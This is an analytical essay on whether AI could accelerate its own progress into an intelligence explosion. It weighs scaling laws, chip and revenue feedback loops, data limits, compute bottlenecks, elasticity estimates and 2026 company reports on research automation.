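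Larger training runs also explain less of recent progress than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. In many cases the number was far lower, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, so these models used at most 170 times as much. By the 2022 formula, that is little more than one step down the table. No one would expect a single step to lead from Chinchilla, which struggled with school mathematics, to a model that proves famous conjectures. Better methods, better data and reinforcement learning must account for most of the improvement.

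### How chips could join the loop

Extra compute can drive an intelligence explosion if AI helps supply it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

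| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | – | 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 5 more on Earth |

The chances assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. They are judgements, but some evidence supports them. Historically, each doubling of total research effort on hardware led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, compared with a central guess of 1.2 for software. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Davidson and Houlden's software figure counts only thinking, while the hardware figure includes laboratories and equipment, and because chips may run into physical limits.

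For chip production, the argument hardly depends on research. If robots can build everything a robot factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones, so their number grows exponentially. Any improvement in the robots' design speeds up this growth. Scarce minerals could slow it down, although innovation has historically more than made up for shortages of raw materials.

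These odds suggest that disappointing returns in software research would delay an explosion without ruling it out, because the slower loops are also more powerful. But the slower loops would give people much more warning. A factory can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. Hardware work is also harder to automate, because experiments have to happen in the physical world and engineers pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down, which leaves little to train an AI on.

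Each loop has its own physical limits, but the gains could still be huge. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software improvements could add about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production between two and five, though five would require solar power collected in space. Researchers have observed the relationship over only a few such jumps, so these estimates extend it well beyond the evidence.

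### How revenue could join it, and what limits spending

Economic growth can create a feedback loop in AI progress, even without robots. Cunningham and colleagues model an economy in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more compute and data collection. That spending can relieve a shortage that would otherwise stall progress.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on how strongly revenue responds to compute. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips. If ten times the compute brings in ten times the revenue, its compute grows exponentially. The growth rate rises over time if ten times the compute brings in twenty times the revenue, and falls if it brings in only five times. Investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect it to arrive.

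The size of the economy limits how far this loop can go unless the loop also makes the economy grow. Davidson and colleagues estimated that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If an industry spent $500 billion on AI in one year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, and its spending doubled every year, it would be spending $16 trillion a year after five years, more than a tenth of the world's current economic output. Long before then, either AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster, or spending growth would have to slow.

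Electricity and public consent could limit the growth of computing power sooner than money does. A company can order chips in months, but power stations and transmission lines usually take years, and a data centre needs permission from people who live near it and may benefit little. More efficient chips help, but not enough to keep power demand flat while the number of chips multiplies. Cunningham and colleagues count power, capital and general economic growth among the likely limits on compute. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for an acceleration were met.

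A slowdown in chip supply would slow progress but not stop it. If the stock of chips grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3.3, and efficiency still tripled each year, the 15-point rule implies a gain of about 10 points a year instead of 15. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that efficiency would keep tripling, because researchers have so far found better methods while their supply of compute for experiments was also growing.

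### Data

A shortage of text once looked like the first limit developers would reach. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Training the model in the third row of the Chinchilla table would use almost half of that stock, and training the one in the fourth row would need more than four times the whole stock.

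McCandlish's disclosure makes the shortage look less urgent. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, and the full 300 trillion would be enough for a run with about 270 times as many operations. Developers often train a small model on far more text than this ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, so they may reach the limit earlier. Good text may also run out long before the total supply does.

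Data quality seems to matter a great deal. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from cleaner and better-chosen training data. Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one state-of-the-art published model recipe and one state-of-the-art public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

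Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is within the range of other estimates for pretraining. About two-thirds of the gain, measured in doublings, came from data. The result supports Millidge for small models. But the largest runs in the experiment took 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth as many as a run of 10^26, and some improvements in model design help only at large scale.

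Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who think a lack of good data could hold back AI, but they also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from each piece of data. A fixed stock of text would then last longer every year. The two views agree about the past more than it seems. If careful selection has made old text far more valuable, the amount of text is a poor guide to how much a model can still learn from it.

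Whether AI can produce the data itself matters more for self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero could do so by playing against itself because the rules of Go decide who has won. In mathematics and programming, answers can often be checked automatically too. A model can attempt a million proofs, a proof checker can discard the wrong ones, and developers can train the next model on the rest. Developers can then use computing power to produce more data, so the stock of human text no longer limits training in these fields.

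The same procedure can train a model to repeat its own mistakes when computers can't check the answers. Developers can pay experts to grade the answers, which is slow and expensive, or have another model grade them, but those grades are only as reliable as the model that gives them.

One test that Epoch AI examined suggests that gains from this kind of training do not spread evenly. Progress on three of Epoch AI's four measures of ability sped up around the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning, but progress on the fourth, WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a situation that developers had not made a focus of their training. If gains stay close to what developers train for, more compute will widen the gap between models' ability at checkable work and their ability at everything else. Checkable work includes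 programming and much of AI engineering.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own computer code that they had not seen in training. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the losses are lower than in the Chinchilla formula. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and the last column of the table converts them into the typical probability of the correct next token.

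| Stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pretraining loss fell sooner than expected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

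Scaling laws predict the opposite pattern. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss should fall by less each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs a much faster increase in compute, much better methods or data, or some mixture of these. OpenAI's record does not show how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from additional compute.

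The exact figure is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that explanation but notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, some early progress would be missing from the record and the later break would look sharper. Training on a larger share of code would also lower a model's loss on code without making it better at everything.

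Anthropic's own record, published in December, partly confirms this. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had never levelled off as OpenAI's had. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

OpenAI's models kept becoming more capable through reinforcement learning even when pretraining was adding little. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. The many observers who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped delivering were therefore largely right about OpenAI, but they were wrong to infer that AI would stall. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Anyone who still expects a plateau now has to explain why two different sources of progress would run out together. But the faster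 trend is less than a year old, and it could end as abruptly as it began.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss also does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in ability. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning, so either loss or the use of reasoning can improve without the other. OpenAI's recent progress may have shifted from better use of reasoning to lower loss.

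Capability scores do show earlier jumps. In a comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that the yearly gain of OpenAI's models on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once and then held steady. This looks more like two companies adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times than a process that keeps accelerating, although there are only two trends, both noisy, so other causes are possible.

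### Whether scaling is enough

Hardly anyone now argues that the methods of 2022 would lead to superintelligence with only more chips and text. People still disagree about whether today's general approach, which pretrains a large neural network and then trains it with reinforcement learning, will get there through more compute and steady refinement or lacks something essential.

Pachocki is close to the first position. He regards most modern AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But his forecast relies on new ideas as well as scale, because he thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027.

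Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview that the age of scaling was ending and a new age of research was beginning. He did not think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. The flat stretch in OpenAI's record supports his description of the years before the interview. Better research may have caused the steep fall that began three months after the interview, so the fall does not show that he was wrong. His point about generalisation also holds, since a person has met perhaps a billion words by adulthood, while models need trillions. Even with this inefficient learning, systems in 2026 have outdone the best people at some very hard problems.

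Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long called language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. One of his arguments was that a model producing its answer token by token has some chance of going wrong at each token, so its chance of staying correct falls exponentially with the answer's length. Models that complete tasks of many hours are strong evidence against this, at least in software. They can detect a failed test and revise their earlier work, which the argument doesn't account for. LeCun's other main claim, that text alone cannot give a machine a proper understanding of the physical world, is harder to assess from results in mathematics and code. This claim matters most for the chip production loop, which needs capable robots.

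The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" failed as a forecast, but his proposal to combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit logical rules has done better. Some of the most impressive mathematics of 2026 came from language models working with the proof checker Lean. This combination is looser than the one Marcus had in mind, because the neural network finds the proof and the rule-based system only checks it.

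If the critics are right that AI is missing an idea, that is more a reason to expect a delayed intelligence explosion than to expect none. More computing power would let companies run more automated researchers to look for the idea. How much this would shorten the search depends on how good the AI of the time is at that kind of research, and a new approach to learning is much harder to check than a mathematical proof.

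## Whether scarce inputs would stop AI from speeding up its own progress

Suppose a company's AI could do the work of a million good researchers, while the company's chips and human staff stayed the same. The AI researchers would have far more ideas than the company could test, because testing an idea usually means training a model on scarce chips. They would also have to wait for people to do any tasks the AI still couldn't. Jones's equation, when applied to AI doing all the research, leaves out both problems, so a value of *r* above 1 is not enough to show that progress would accelerate.

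### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as gas can replace coal in generating electricity. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like car bodies and wheels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs lies between these extremes. When the relative price of the two inputs changes by 1%, a company trying to minimize its costs changes the ratio in which it uses them by σ%. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips and σ is 2, the company will use four times (2²) as many chips per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as many, because chips cannot do much of what the researchers did.

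The usual formula for research output *F*, given experimental compute *K* and labour *L*, is

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The factors of one half make the two inputs equally important at the start. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows a company that starts with one unit of each input, keeps its compute fixed and adds labour.

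| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | None |

If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can raise output to any level. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling that depends on the chips. Near that ceiling, research effort hardly grows while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

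In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) examined an argument from Epoch AI that used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. At that value, AI research could never go more than about six times as fast on today's chips. Davidson thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and puts the elasticity for AI research between about 0.83 and 1. Factory estimates usually come from cases where the amount of labour per machine varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median.

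Davidson's range is a judgement, and he gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. But even the strict factory value would allow a burst of progress. Four months at six times the usual pace would produce two years' worth of progress.

### What the leading companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could check how strongly companies shifted from researchers towards computing.

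The answer depended on how they measured compute. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means chips and researchers are strong substitutes. When they counted experiments near the size of a company's largest training run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

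The same history can produce both results because training runs grew so fast. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest training run becomes eight times as big. A fixed amount of computing then costs half as much, but an experiment a hundredth the size of the largest run costs four times as much. Depending on which price is used, companies were either buying much more computing as it got cheaper, or still paying for experiments that were getting more expensive because they could not do without them.

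In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress accelerates if σ and *r* are both above 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if it would also do so with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data, although the −0.10 is supposed to describe how companies trade those experiments against staff. The result for raw compute is also fragile. In one check, calculating computing prices differently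 lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

Other evidence suggests that the most extreme form of the bottleneck, in which the inputs are perfect complements, is unlikely, though a moderate one is still possible. Davidson points out that whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This may not help if only near-frontier experiments matter, because the largest training run benefits equally and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. But Davidson also notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, and algorithmic progress did not slow down.

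A comment on Davidson's post adds that experimental compute grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and extra chips would be nearly useless. Companies keep buying chips, which suggests that the two are not strong complements. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown as raw compute has.

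Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked through the intermediate case where σ is 1. They put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If chips are fixed, extra labour has only a third of its usual effect, so the returns to research fall by a factor of three. An *r* of 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and progress no longer accelerates, even though the formula puts no ceiling on it. But if every gain in efficiency also increased the number of useful experiments in proportion, both inputs would grow and *r* would stay at 1.9. The result therefore depends largely on how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work in the largest models.

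It is hard to tell from company records whether scarce inputs would stop AI from speeding up its own progress, because chips, staff and training runs all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to know how well methods from small training runs carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials. But testing a method at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

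### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that small experiments can miss much of the gain from better algorithms. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

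They attribute most of the rest to methods whose benefits grow with scale. The main one is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. As compute *C* rises, the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for Transformers and *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At the 2023 scale of about 10^22 operations, the advantage reaches a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain.

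If companies stopped adding chips, much of the measured progress in algorithms might therefore stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used an earlier version of these figures to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Scarce compute could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, because a method that greatly improves large models may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test.

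These results are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, while the figures for 2023 apply to training runs with more than 10,000 times as much compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 36,000. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and better data. Patel and Han's comparison, which did include data, implies that efficiency in runs of at most 10^19 operations also doubled about every 13 months. Progress at small scale has been slower than the headline figures suggest, but still substantial.

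Past research may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find with a fixed number of chips. Compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so methods that improve with scale were the most valuable to look for. A million AI researchers who couldn't get more chips would have good reason to look for methods that don't depend on more compute. Davidson makes a more general version of this point, using Charles Jones's hypothesis that economies gradually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. He suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

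This reply is plausible, but nobody has shown that enough improvements of the other kind exist. Eth and Davidson give a reason to doubt it in Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research. Growing compute may have kept making new, easy discoveries possible, and a fixed supply of chips would not. Forethought acknowledges in a later note that past progress could be misleading in either direction. If each scale of compute has its own stock of possible discoveries, the stock at the scale where companies stopped adding chips could be much larger or smaller than those at earlier scales.

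### When AI can do some research tasks but not others

A million AI systems doing research are less useful if some of the work still needs people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models AI research as a large set of complementary tasks. In his model, progress depends on AI's capability (the share of tasks it can do) and its efficiency (its output per unit of inference compute).

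Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks instantly and people concentrate on the rest. If *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, research can speed up by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − *a*))^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The limit is about 6 with half the tasks automated and about 370 with 90% automated. Efficiency gains alone therefore hit a limit that depends on human labour. Capability gains alone fail because the same chips must cover more and more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour never grows.

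Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its returns, in the same way as *r*. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit in the formula doubles. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly it accelerates.

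He estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency on fixed tasks by the growth rate of staff numbers at leading companies. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.92) and staff numbers by a factor of about 2.4 (a rate of 0.86), so his estimate is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

To estimate capability returns, he starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Automating the remaining tasks raises the limit steeply because tasks are complements, which brings capability returns to 3.45.

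| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The intervals come from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. In 49% of the simulations, both returns exceed 1, which produces a self-sustaining acceleration. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

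The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the variation in whether a simulation accelerates, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

Published estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. Falling prices for running open models imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 3.2 a year. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues report imply a factor of only about 1.1 when limited to those that don't depend on scale. If the lower figure were right, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and progress could not accelerate. Tadepalli gives it a weight of one-sixth. A low weight seems reasonable because the figure is based on the cost of training older models, while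 his calculation requires the cost of running current ones.

The capability estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. Tadepalli had only 15 tasks longer than four hours from which to estimate the distribution of the longest tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than much of AI research, so the time horizon may exaggerate how much research AI can take over. Using METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would instead raise the estimate to about 4.1. Moderate errors in either direction matter little, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

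The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never wait for an experiment or for a new model to finish training. The 49% therefore does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, and including it would lower the figure. Accounting for better research judgement could raise it. The model treats an AI with better judgement than any person as merely more efficient, but such an AI might choose directions that no number of ordinary researchers would have tried.

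### Ways round slow experiments and retraining

Eth and Davidson expected a fixed supply of chips to slow AI research without necessarily preventing an acceleration. They first estimated *r* at 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for the shortage of experiments. They proposed their workarounds in March 2025, and later evidence has supported some more than others.

One option is to run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results show that a single small test can mislead, but they also suggest that testing a method at several small sizes can reveal, with little compute, that its benefits grow with scale. The Transformer's steeper improvement was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, in experiments that took three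 days on eight old chips. This approach would not catch a method that works only above a certain size. Reinforcement learning may partly be such a method, since Forethought's note cites evidence that small models stop improving from it much earlier than large ones.

Another workaround is to get more out of each experiment. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Nobody has measured how much compute this would save, and the savings are limited. If a company wastes 90% of its experimental compute, eliminating the waste would make its chips ten times as productive, but any further improvement would have to come from another source.

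Eth and Davidson also suggested shifting to research that needs fewer chips, such as light fine-tuning and better scaffolding (the ordinary software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Later progress partly supports them, since OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning while pretraining was adding little. But large-scale reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, so its success is weak evidence that AI research could progress with few experiments. Their most radical suggestion, that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems designed by hand, has no support so far.

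To reduce the delay caused by retraining, they proposed using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, and suggested that training time might approach zero. If Ord is right that every generation needs some minimum time, training time could not approach zero, and the acceleration could be large but would be finite.

Shorter training runs also lose some of the advantage of methods that work best at large scale, because a run that takes a third of the time on the same chips uses a third of the compute. A company would have to choose between producing new generations of AI quickly and getting the full benefit of its best algorithms.

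## How strong the feedback is in late 2026

Researchers have to estimate the strength of the feedback from company records, outside tests and the pace of progress, because no company has held the number of its chips and staff constant to see whether progress would keep speeding up.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues published the most explicit estimate in September 2026. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires

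*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the returns to research, and *x* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch's capability index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase. They set *r* at 1 because, by the estimates they chose, efficiency, research staff and chips had all roughly tripled each year. The condition becomes 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so one more index point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

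This number follows from a single doubling of efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, keeping the pace steady through that doubling takes twice as much research effort. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double what the same staff and chips get done, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

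Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI helped engineers at all, and one trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

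The 9% could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. That gain also covers only people's own work, and research needs experiments too. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, making people four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That would reduce the 9% to about 3% per point.

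This average could also be out of date, because AI became much more useful over the period it covers. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

The threshold depends on *r*. In one estimate in their collection, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so even a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The data are weak, but it is reasonable to conclude from them that the feedback is below the threshold and getting stronger.

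### How fast progress can get below the threshold

The product *r* × *x* × 6.5 is the strength of the feedback. A strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to half a unit more, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of two units. In the same model, if chips and staff keep growing at a steady rate, feedback of constant strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *s*). The table assumes that *r* is 1.

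| Productivity gain per index point | Strength of feedback | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.20 | 1.2 times |
| 6% | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 times |
| Above 15.4% | Above 1 | Keeps rising |

A company could therefore more than double its pace and still need new chips and staff to maintain it. Small changes in the feedback have large effects close to the threshold. For example, an increase from 12% to 14% a point more than doubles the eventual pace, yet no survey of engineers could detect that increase.

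### Narrow accelerations and growth spurts

The index measures ability as a single number, but the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration confined to those abilities "narrow". AI could improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and optimisation, because computers can check the results, while the abilities most of the economy needs improve slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, and expect it to bring solutions to old mathematical problems but only slow progress in messier fields.

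That is a fair description of 2026, and it means that a lack of visible economic effects is poor evidence against strong feedback. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They would probably have answered much the same way if AI research had been accelerating. But a narrow acceleration might broaden. An AI that is good only at optimisation could still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything.

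Acceleration can also reach a limit. Suppose a training run spends 50 units of compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts it to just over 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. Some processes can also be improved only so far. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfecting the program can only double its speed.

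Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The feedback passes the threshold for a while, then falls below it and stays there until AI learns to help with the part of the work holding back the rest. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. A few months of very fast progress could be either a spurt or the start of something longer.

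### What the companies report

In November, OpenAI published success rates for the research tasks its staff hand to coding agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

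The 25% success rate is surprising, since running models efficiently is one of the areas where Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most. Their expectation could still be right if people delegate harder problems in this area, or if a rare success saves a lot of compute, which the success rate doesn't measure.

Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success. Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation did less work in total than humans. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 by the November report. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

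Anthropic has similarly reported that the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Its staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

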